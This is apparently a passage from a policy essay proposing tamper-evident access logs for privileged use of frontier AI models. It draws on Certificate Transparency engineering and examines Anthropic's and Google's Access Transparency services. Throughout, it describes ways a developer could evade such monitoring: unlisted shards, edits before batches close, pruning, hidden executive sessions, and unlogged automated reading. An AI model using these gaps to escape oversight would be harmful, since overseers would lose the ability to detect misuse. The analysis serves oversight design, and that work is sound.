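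The log may have more effect on the plotter's helpers. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, which discourages opposition. An engineer asked to open a restricted model for the chief executive must decide before knowing whether the coup will succeed, and a permanent record with copies abroad is a reason to refuse. This deterrent also disappears if AI systems have replaced the engineers.

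Punishment also requires that someone still has the power to impose it. Browser makers keep that power however a certificate authority misuses its certificates, but the leader of a successful coup can dismiss the prosecutors, judges and regulators at home. Foreign courts, governments and chip suppliers might still impose penalties, especially if they held copies of the log and had agreed beforehand which violations would trigger them. Even that could fail in the most extreme case, which Forethought fears, where whoever seized the country with the leading AI went on to control the rest of the world. Penalties for early violations, such as dismissal for a single unapproved session, are therefore the most likely to deter a would-be coup leader, because directors and courts would still have the power to impose them.

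## What to log, how much, and how to divide it

Readers can act on an access log within hours only if it is short enough to read and detailed enough to judge. Its length and detail depend on what counts as one entry. A developer could log every fragment of text a model produces, or only each new copy of the weights. Logging every fragment would make the log billions of times larger. Certificate logs show how much a public log can hold.

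### From thousands of certificates a day to millions

*What's the load on a CT log?*, a March 2014 message to an internet standards mailing list, estimated that about 5,000 new certificates appeared each day and called this a trivial load. By late 2025, Let's Encrypt alone was frequently issuing ten million a day. In July 2026, Cloudflare counted 5.51 billion entries in its Nimbus2026 log, which was growing by 610,214 an hour, or about 14.6 million a day. At that rate, the log takes in 5,000 entries every 30 seconds. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* shows 1.54 billion entries in a log that covers half a year and is growing by about 10.3 million a day.

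The logs contain many more entries than there are certificates. Authorities typically log both the precertificate and the final certificate, and copies of each usually spread to other logs, although browsers require only two or three timestamps. In a 2025 talk on Merkle Tree Certificates, DeBlasio pointed out that someone monitoring N logs may therefore download the same certificate up to 2N times.

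This growth strained logs built to the 2013 specification. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt kept its logs in relational databases, and each one grew to between 7 and 10 terabytes. A test log failed when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes. Running the logs in the cloud cost nearly seven figures a year, and the databases were repeatedly overloaded when people tried to read a whole log. Operators of such logs reported sending out 1 to 2 gigabits a second, or 11 to 22 terabytes a day.

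Operators protected themselves by limiting how fast anyone could read their logs. Sectigo allowed 30 requests a second from each IP address and 125 in total (Katerbarg 2025, *Stricter rate limits enabled on Sabre and Mammoth log shards*). DigiCert made its logs faster by returning 32 entries per request instead of 256 (Blevins 2024, *Yeti2025 and Nessie2025 performance improvements*), but Andrew Ayer replied that his monitor could now fetch only 64 entries a second from one address. At that speed, a monitor would read 5.5 million entries a day, less than two-fifths of what Nimbus2026 now takes in, and would fall further behind every day.

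Ayer attributes six of the 23 log failures he counted to the wrong storage model. Running a log was so costly and difficult that by 2025 only six organisations, including Cloudflare, still did so.

### Logs as plain files

The newer logs that Chrome accepts, known as static or tiled logs, store the tree as ordinary files of 256 items each. To find entry 1,000,000, a reader divides by 256, which gives 3,906 with 64 left over. The entry is at position 64 in file 3,906, counting both from zero.

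Other files contain 256 hashes from one level of the tree. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, a reader can use one such file to compute the next eight levels. A tree of a billion entries has 30 levels, so four layers of files cover it. To construct an inclusion proof, the reader downloads about four files of 8 KB each and computes the necessary hashes. The download is more than thirty times the size of the 960-byte proof, but the operator no longer has to compute anything. A full file never changes, so ordinary web caches can store and serve it to everyone.

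Let's Encrypt tested the design for a year by logging all its certificates in three such logs, and one server comfortably handled the writes for each log (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). The software, Sunlight, should let a monitor with a 10-gigabit connection fetch an entire log in a couple of hours (*The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*). Let's Encrypt scheduled its older logs to shut down on 28 February 2026.

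Valsorda writes in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that his firm's log, Tuscolo, costs $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth. In June 2026 it took up 314 GiB and sent 400 to 800 megabits a second. Tuscolo is small partly because few large certificate authorities submit to it, but he expects it to need at most 2.75 terabytes even if each half-year brings two billion entries. The lower cost has attracted new operators. An April 2026 discussion of a dashboard by Valsorda mentions logs run by eight organisations.

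Tiled logs have drawbacks. Monitors need new software to read them, and McPherrin warns that anyone who doesn't update will see only part of the system. Cloud storage companies often charge for every read, and even a demonstration log that browsers did not trust was soon serving more than 300 GB a day (Transparency.dev's *I built a new certificate transparency log in 2024*). Valsorda also calls backups useless for a log. Restoring yesterday's copy would erase entries for which the operator has already signed receipts. The operator of an access log should therefore write each entry to several disks before signing its receipt.

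In the April discussion, John Schanck reported that Mozilla's system for tracking revoked certificates was falling behind on several logs of the older type, so certificates with timestamps only from those logs reached it slowly or not at all.

### How much people use AI models

AI use is on a much larger scale. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interface, up 40 per cent in three months. That is about 46 trillion a day. According to *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (EconoTimes, 2026), one new model, Gemini 4 Neon, had processed 100 trillion tokens by 4 December, 16 days after its launch.

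None of these figures separates out use by the company's own staff, so any estimate of privileged use requires assumptions. Ten thousand privileged sessions a day, ten times the number assumed so far, would be a generous estimate for a large developer. For ordinary use, a billion requests a day is a convenient round number, about one for each of OpenAI's active users, who numbered more than a billion in July (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026)).

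```
every token:               46 trillion × 32 bytes  ≈ 1.5 petabytes a day
every request:             1 billion × 32 bytes    = 32 GB a day
every privileged session:  10,000 × 1 KB           = 10 MB a day
```

The first two lines allow only for a hash, while the third allows for a readable entry like the sample. A billion requests a day is 68 times the rate at which Nimbus2026 is growing, and in two days would produce as many entries as the largest half-year certificate log so far, which has 1.93 billion. The privileged sessions would take up 3.65 GB a year, which fits on a memory stick.

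### Choosing the entry

The five main choices differ in what they tell a reader as well as in size. The last two volumes are also assumptions:

| One entry for each | Entries a day | What a reader learns | What the entry can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, for all users | 46 trillion | Almost nothing from a hash | The meaning of the conversation |
| Request, for all users | 1 billion | How many requests arrived, and when | How separate requests fit together |
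| Privileged session | 10,000 | Who used which model, when and for what stated reason | Everything the user or the model did during the session |
| Grant of access | 100 | Who may use which model, until when and with whose approval | Whether and how often they used it |
| Copy of the weights | 10 | Who made the copy and where it went | All use of the model at the new location |

Logging a hash of each token would let anyone read the conversation, because they could hash every token in the model's limited vocabulary and match the results to the log. Adding random data to each token before hashing would prevent this but make an already large log even larger. One hash of the whole conversation would detect changes to the text just as well.

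Logging every customer's requests is possible but would serve little purpose, because readers could not use the hashes to tell the few privileged requests from the rest. Logging only privileged requests is more realistic. If each of the 10,000 daily sessions contained 100 requests, the log would take in a million entries a day, less than a tenth of what Nimbus2026 handles. The number of entries people can review is a tighter limit than storage.

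Grants and copies of weights are rare enough for people to read every entry, and each required approval that somebody could have refused. But "copy" needs a careful definition. A developer may load the same weights onto thousands of servers to run a model, and if the log recorded each load, those routine entries could hide one copy sent somewhere unusual. The log could instead have one entry for each approved deployment, listing its servers, and a separate entry for any copy to a machine outside that list.

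Sessions are the most difficult choice because an AI agent can do so much in one. If staff member 0417 starts a thousand agents at 21:40 and each acts every ten seconds, the agents will have taken 2.88 million actions by 05:40. That session produces the same 1 KB entry as one in which 0417 asks a single question. The entry should therefore state limits in advance, such as the number of agents, the tools and networks they may use, and a closing time. The gate could stop the session at any of those limits until someone logs a new entry. Agents that start other agents should pass on the session's number, or the work could continue under a number that no reader connects with 0417.

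### One hash for a batch

The log can also cover individual actions without containing them. The developer builds a separate hash tree over each batch of actions and logs only its root. For 0417's agents, an hourly entry might contain:

```
session number, batch number, time, number of actions, root of the batch
```

Each hourly batch holds 360,000 actions, so proving that one action belongs to its batch takes 19 hashes. Proving that the batch's entry is in a log of four million entries takes another 22. The two proofs total 41 hashes, or 1,312 bytes, and the session adds only eight entries to the log. Grouping a billion ordinary requests a day by the minute would produce 1,440 roots, or 46 KB of hashes instead of 32 GB.

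The batch number and the number of actions help an inspector spot omissions. An inspector who receives batches 3 and 5 knows to ask for batch 4. If an entry records 360,000 actions and the developer hands over 359,000, the inspector can see that some are missing before recomputing the root.

A drawback of batching is that the log does not fix an action until the batch closes. With hourly batches, someone who controls the recorder has up to an hour to change or remove what it has recorded. One-minute batches shorten that to a minute and would add 480 entries to the log for 0417's session, which is still very few.

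The more serious weakness is that the detail has to survive somewhere else. How much is lost depends on what disappears:

- If the text of one action is gone but its hash remains, investigators cannot learn what that action was. They can still verify every other action in the batch.
- If the hashes are gone too, investigators cannot verify even the actions whose text survives, because they can no longer construct the proofs.
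- If everything is gone, the root shows only that somebody committed to a batch of data at that time.

The hashes are therefore worth storing separately from the text. The hashes for 0417's whole session take up 92 MB, and with random data mixed in they reveal nothing about the content, so several outside organisations could keep copies. The text might run to many gigabytes and contain dangerous material, which makes it harder to find anyone to store it.

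Valsorda's directory of encryption keys has the same weakness on a small scale. Its log contains only hashes of the keys, and the keys themselves are in an ordinary database. The program saves each key before adding the log entry, because outsiders could not tell whether a missing key had been lost or was malicious and being withheld. The same order would suit an access log. The log could wait to accept the root until an outside custodian confirms that it has stored the encrypted detail.

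Replacing detail with hashes loses less in a certificate log than in an access log. Entries for Merkle Tree Certificates, the planned replacement for today's certificates, contain a hash of each website's public key instead of the key. According to DeBlasio, using hashes and leaving out signatures makes entries about 11 times smaller today and would make them about 100 times smaller with quantum-safe keys. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a domain owner who sees an unfamiliar hash knows the certificate is unauthorised even without the key. Researchers who study weak keys will have to obtain the keys elsewhere. Like those researchers, every reader of an access log would need more than the hashes, because nobody has a list of the hashes that legitimate conversations should produce.

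### Dividing a log by expiry date

Operators keep certificate logs manageable by dividing them into separate logs called shards, usually by expiry date. A certificate that expires on 30 January 2027 goes into a log for the first half of 2027, even if it was issued the previous November. By July, everything in that log has expired, and the operator can stop accepting entries, archive the log and delete it from the server. If logs were divided by issue date, the operator would have to keep each one online for months after its period ended, because certificates issued on the last day would still be valid.

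Even this clean end has caused disputes. When Valsorda's firm took its log for the second half of 2025 offline in January 2026, the log's archive exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Ayer objected that a new monitor would have to download that archive to confirm that the log contained no unexpired certificates for its domains. The log contained none, but its absence would have set off alarms in some monitors, so the firm put it back online for reading. Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, was still working through some of the 2025 logs and expected to give up for lack of resources.

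Access records have no expiry date and may matter for decades. Fortunately, a developer need not divide an access log to save space. At 10 MB a day, fifty years of sessions would take up about 183 GB, less than Tuscolo stores now. There may be other reasons to divide it, such as a classified project or a data centre in another country:

| Division | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| By period, such as a quarter | Readers can check a finished log once and archive it | A slow pattern of misuse may stretch over several logs |
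| By model | A reader responsible for one model needs only one log | A renamed or retrained model starts a new log |
| By site | Each site's gate relies on its own log, so a failure at one does not stop the others | One person's sessions may end up in several logs |

Dividing the logs by site also makes it possible to check transfers between sites. If staff member 0388 copies the weights from one data centre to another, the first site's log should record a departure and the second site's log an arrival. A departure without an arrival means that the copy went somewhere else or that someone failed to log the arrival.

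### The log that nobody reads

Each additional log gives an operator another place to hide entries. A developer with four sites, three restricted models and a new log each quarter for every model at every site would have 48 logs a year. A regulator who reads 47 of them will find that every proof succeeds and every witness has signed, and may never learn that the 48th exists. The developer could also open a separate log just for the chief executive's access.

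On the web, Google signs Chrome's list of accepted logs, but different browsers can have different lists. In November 2025, Rob Stradling noted in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* that Sectigo operated all the 2027 logs that Apple's list marked as usable, while several other logs were still pending. A signature on a list shows who published it, but not whether everyone received the same list or what it contained last month.

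The list of shards should therefore be a transparency log itself. This directory would work as follows:

1. Before a new shard takes any entries, the developer logs its name, its public key and what it covers in the directory.
2. The gate accepts receipts only from shards in the directory.
3. When a shard closes, the developer logs its final tree head.
4. Readers download the whole directory, check that witnesses have signed its current tree head, and then read every shard it lists.

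With 48 shards a year, the directory would gain 96 entries, few enough for a regulator to read in full. Without the second step, the developer could run a shard that wasn't on any list. Witnesses can then ensure that the gate and the regulator have the same directory.

Merkle Tree Certificates offer a simpler partial check. Each authority numbers its logs consecutively from 1, so if a monitor finds logs 1, 2 and 4, log 3 must also exist. But the numbering does not reveal a hidden log at the end of the series, such as log 5 in this example.

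### Removing old entries without changing the tree

Merkle Tree Certificates also reduce the need for shards, because an authority can prune a log, deleting old entries, and keep using it. The authority sets a minimum index, the number of the first entry it still publishes, and may delete everything before that entry. It keeps just enough hashes to rebuild the root.

In the seven-entry log of 14 September, a minimum index of 3 would let the operator delete entries 0, 1 and 2, including entry 1, which records the copying of the weights. The operator would keep the hash g, which covers entries 0 and 1, and the hash c, which covers entry 2. The root and the inclusion proof for entry 3 (c, g and l) would stay the same. Someone who had saved entry 1 and its old inclusion proof could still show that it was in the log, but a new reader would know only that an entry had been there.

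Benjamin and colleagues recommend that browser makers set a retention period, and that an authority delete an entry only when that entry and all earlier ones expired at least that long ago. With a period of six months, a new monitor might see only six months of a domain's history. Access entries have no expiry date to count from, so any period would be arbitrary, and there are too few entries to require a short one.

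If a law did require deletion, pruning would at least prevent a developer from deleting only the embarrassing entries. Pruning removes entries from the start of the log, so a developer can't delete one without deleting every earlier one, and outsiders can see where the remaining entries begin. The regulator should have its own complete copy before the developer prunes the log.

### What counts, times and names give away

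A public log reveals more than its individual entries were meant to disclose. Valsorda's dashboard counts the timestamps in new certificates, and he could see from those counts alone that Let's Encrypt began to prefer tiled logs on 27 March 2026. The growth of an access log could similarly reveal work on a new model before its release, and attackers might infer from a burst of security testing at 3 a.m. that the developer has found a serious flaw and not yet fixed it.

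The developer could give regulators each entry immediately and the public only daily totals, published a month late. The public could check these totals if the log had committed to each day's entries that same day. A long gap or sudden increase in activity would still show up in the totals, but usually only after the release or repair had happened.

Names need separate protection. A verifiable random function, the keyed hash that could hide staff numbers from outsiders, produces the same code for the same input every time. A reader who cannot identify 0417 can therefore still collect every session under 0417's code. If the code falls silent during a fortnight when one engineer posted holiday photographs, the reader may be able to guess whose it is. Adding the month to the input would limit this:

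```
code = VRF(private key, staff number || month)
```

Each employee would then have twelve codes a year, and outsiders could link an employee's sessions only within the same month. They would miss slower patterns, such as someone opening an unrestricted model once a month for a year. An auditor would need all the codes to find those.

The developer should hand over the codes before the month begins. In Valsorda's directory, the operator can honour a deletion request by refusing to compute the code for a user's address, after which nobody can find that user's history. A developer could use the same method to hide a departing executive's sessions.

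Free text is also risky because nobody can delete it from the log later. Valsorda hashes the keys in his log partly to stop people from submitting offensive messages as keys. The reason field of an access log could contain a customer's name, details of an unrepaired flaw or an accusation against a colleague. The public entry could give a category, a project number and a hash of the full reason, while the regulator receives the text.

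## A log in use: Anthropic's record of staff access to customer content

At least one AI developer already runs an append-only log that outsiders can check, although it covers access to customer data rather than to models. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Access Transparency* describes a service that records each time the company's staff view the prompts or responses of certain business customers. Anthropic also commits these records to a signed log, still in beta, and each customer can check its own records.

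Customers have reason to want a record of staff access because Anthropic now stores text that some of them would rather it discarded. For its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it keeps prompts and responses for 30 days, because sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that this policy held up purchases in regulated industries. Eight members of a financial-sector group that includes Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months working with Anthropic on the terms they would need. The group's president said these included "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

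The log is newer than the rest of the service. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes the records but no log, while the November version describes both. Both versions print the same sample record, dated 8 June, but only the later one gives it a position in a log, so the sample's date does not show that the log existed in June. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention other changes to the page on 10 July but, up to 9 November, do not appear to announce the log. Anthropic must have revised the page on or after 21 October, because the November version uses a software interface released that day, but it could have added the log at any time between the two versions.

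### One event, field by field

Anthropic has modified the internal tools that can reach covered content so that they generate an event each time someone views it. The event appears in a feed of account activity that the customer can already download. The sample event contains the following:

| Field | Sample value | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time of access | 8 June 2026, 17:12:06 UTC | When someone opened the message |
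| Time of recording | 17:12:09 UTC | When Anthropic recorded the event |
| Person | Always blank | Only that it was a member of Anthropic's staff |
| Department | Safeguards | Which team opened the message |
| Reason code | Safety review | Which permitted purpose applied |
| Message identifier | msg_1234ABCD | Which message it was |
| Position in the log | 41 | That this is the log's 42nd entry, counting from zero |

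The message identifier is the most useful field. Every model response includes one, so a customer that saves the identifiers with a record of who made each request can find exactly what Anthropic's staff read. Without saved identifiers, the customer can tell only that staff read some of its content.

Anthropic never names the employee, though many other events in the same feed identify the customer's own users. For example, Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* explains that when a user copies an item made with Claude, the event identifies that user. Leaving out employees' identities protects their privacy but also hides patterns. If 30 events appear in one afternoon, the customer cannot tell whether 30 reviewers each opened one message or one reviewer opened them all. Giving each employee a code would let the customer distinguish these cases without learning anyone's name.

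The reason codes form a closed list. In June there were two, one for safety reviews and one for responding to an incident that affected the customer. The July revision added two for preserving content beyond the usual period, one for investigations of policy violations and one for evidence for child safety reports. Anthropic can add more codes and promises to update the page if it does.

The July revision also removed a check that customers could have made. In June, Anthropic said that preservation always followed a human review, so a preservation event without an earlier access event would have been suspicious. Anthropic has since clarified that an automated system can also start preservation, so that pattern may not indicate a problem.

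A customer can notice a missing event from the positions of the events in the log. All the entries concern the same customer, so a customer that receives events 41 and 43 can ask for event 42. If Anthropic uses the same tree as Certificate Transparency, the inclusion proof for event 41 in a log of 42 entries takes three hashes, or 96 bytes, which cover entry 40, entries 32 to 39 and entries 0 to 31.

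A customer can divide its account into workspaces, perhaps one for each team. The proof does not cover one of the two fields that identify the workspace in an event, because that field is not part of the log entry. Anthropic could change it later without causing any proof to fail. This matters little if the customer has saved its message identifiers, because its own records then show which team sent the request.

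### What the record leaves out

The service covers prompts and responses sent through Anthropic's main programming interface, including its version on Amazon's cloud, and through the coding tool Claude Code when the customer uses an API key. It does not cover the consumer plans, the chat application that Anthropic sells to companies, uploaded files, or requests sent in batches. It also excludes the versions of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer on their own platforms. Customers have to request the service, and Anthropic decides who is eligible. Companies that resell Claude to their own users cannot get it.

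Anthropic does not count automated processing as access, so safety classifiers and abuse-detection systems can read every message without creating an access event. Anthropic states this explicitly and adds that "an empty feed means no human at Anthropic has viewed your content". That is true only if every route to the content passes through a tool that generates events.

Human and automated access may also become harder to tell apart. Suppose an AI model summarizes a hundred of a bank's conversations, and an employee reads the summary. The employee learns what the bank was doing without opening a message. The documentation describes the automated systems as having no interactive human access, but does not say whether reading the summary counts as a view. As AI takes over more of the reviewing, the number of recorded views could fall even if Anthropic learns just as much about its customers.

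### Comparison with a certificate log

The proofs come closest to what a certificate log provides. A customer that has saved a signed tree head can detect any later attempt to delete event 41 or change its reason code. This protection does not cover events from before Anthropic created that customer's log. Anthropic refers customers to a separate guide, *Verify Access Transparency events with the transparency log*, for the details. The main page does not state the tree's format, how customers obtain the signing key, how soon an event enters the tree or whether outside witnesses cosign the tree heads, all of which determine how strong the proofs are. By contrast, Google's *log details* publishes the file layout, the address of the current tree head and the public key for Google's log of Android system modules, so anyone can check that log.

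Anthropic's system does not block unlogged views. Anthropic states that the service records access but does not restrict it, and in the sample it recorded the event three seconds after the employee opened the message.

Customers that manage their own encryption keys are closer to being able to refuse access. They keep their keys with a cloud provider, which logs Anthropic's use of them. The provider could in principle work like Ryan's decryption device and release a key only after receiving proof that the log contained the request. Anthropic's systems currently keep the key for short periods after using it, so one use recorded by the provider may cover several views.

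The provider's log still gives the customer some evidence from a source other than Anthropic. If it showed heavy use of the key during a week when Anthropic recorded no views, the customer could ask why. Automated systems would often explain the use, so this check could catch a large discrepancy but probably not a single unrecorded view.

Each log has only one customer to read it, so a split view would involve Anthropic showing the customer one record and later showing a court or a bank examiner another. A customer can protect itself by saving every tree head and giving copies to its auditor. Witnesses would help customers that had not done this, but the witnesses would learn from the size of each log how often Anthropic's staff had opened that customer's messages.

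The log's main strength is that the customer has a reason to read it. A bank that sees an event for a message about a planned merger can look up the message, judge whether anything in it called for a safety review and demand an explanation. However, the bank is in a weaker position than a domain owner, who has a list of the certificates they ordered, because the bank did not order the safety review and cannot see what prompted it.

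Customers that choose fully automated review will have a simpler test. Under the arrangement that Help Net Security describes, warnings of misuse go to these customers, and Anthropic's employees do not read them. Customers can also choose to store the data themselves, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that this option was now available to enterprise customers. If a customer that had chosen automated review received an event marked as a safety review, the event would be as suspicious as a certificate from an authority the domain's owner had never used.

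Anthropic also writes the entries and runs the log itself, so customers have to trust its internal tools to record every view.

Staff access events can take two business days to reach the customer, so a view on a Friday evening might not appear until Tuesday. Other events in the same feed usually appear within about a minute, so the feed itself doesn't cause the delay. Anthropic warns customers not to use staff access events as real-time alerts. A few days may make little difference when staff have read private text, since nobody can undo the reading. The delay would matter more if the log recorded access to a model that can help with a break-in.

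### Google's older service

Google has a similar and older service, also called Access Transparency, for customers of its cloud and office software. According to Google's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, each entry gives the affected resource, what staff did to it, the time, the reason and information about the staff member, such as their location. Google's *Access Transparency*, which covers the office software, lists the kinds of work logged, including help that a customer requested by phone, engineering investigations into support requests and recovery from an outage. As with Anthropic's service, only some customers can have it. Google's *Access Transparency log events* lists only certain business and education editions.

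The reason given in a Google entry can include a support case number, which makes Google's entries easier to judge than Anthropic's. Google's *Overview of Access Transparency* suggests that customers check whether staff opened only the products and data they had asked for help with. If a company reported a fault in its email and Google's staff opened its payroll files under that case number, the company could find the mismatch by comparing the entry with its request. Anthropic's code for a safety review gives customers nothing to compare with a request of their own.

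Anthropic's log includes proofs, unlike Google's. Google delivers its entries alongside its ordinary audit logs, and customers apparently have to trust that nobody at Google has altered them. A customer that keeps its own copy would notice a later change but would struggle to prove it without Google's signature on the list. The best design would combine Google's case numbers with Anthropic's proofs.

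### From reading messages to using a model

Neither company's service covers privileged access as defined at the start. If staff member 0417 worked under Anthropic's system, opening a bank's conversation at 21:40 would add an entry to the bank's log. Opening model A without safeguards would not add an entry to anyone's. To record the second kind of access, Anthropic would have to change most parts of the system:

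| Part | Now | For privileged use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| What creates an entry | A person views a customer's message | Someone opens a restricted model or copies its weights |
| When Anthropic makes the entry | Seconds after the view, in the sample | Before the session starts |
| Person | Blank | A code for each employee |
| Reason | One of a few general codes | The number of an approved project and a specific purpose |
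| Automated activity | Not recorded as access | Recorded when an AI agent uses a restricted model |
| Readers | The affected customer | A regulator, an auditor and an independent director, with totals for the public |
| Delay before readers see it | Up to two business days | About a minute |

The first change looks fairly easy. Anthropic's internal tools already generate an event whenever someone views a customer's message, and the tool that opens an unreleased model could do the same. Letting an outside party control access through that tool would be harder.

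A single log would also have to replace the separate customer logs. Because each customer's log is private, outsiders cannot add up how often Anthropic's staff read customers' messages or compare one month with the next. That is acceptable when the only person harmed is the customer who can see the log. The people whom an unrestricted model could harm do not have accounts with Anthropic, so they would have no log to check.

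The hardest part may be finding a reader with enough influence. Anthropic designed its new storage arrangement with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Customers this large could also demand a log of how staff use unreleased models, but they negotiated over who could see their own data and have much less reason to press for a log of sessions that don't involve it.
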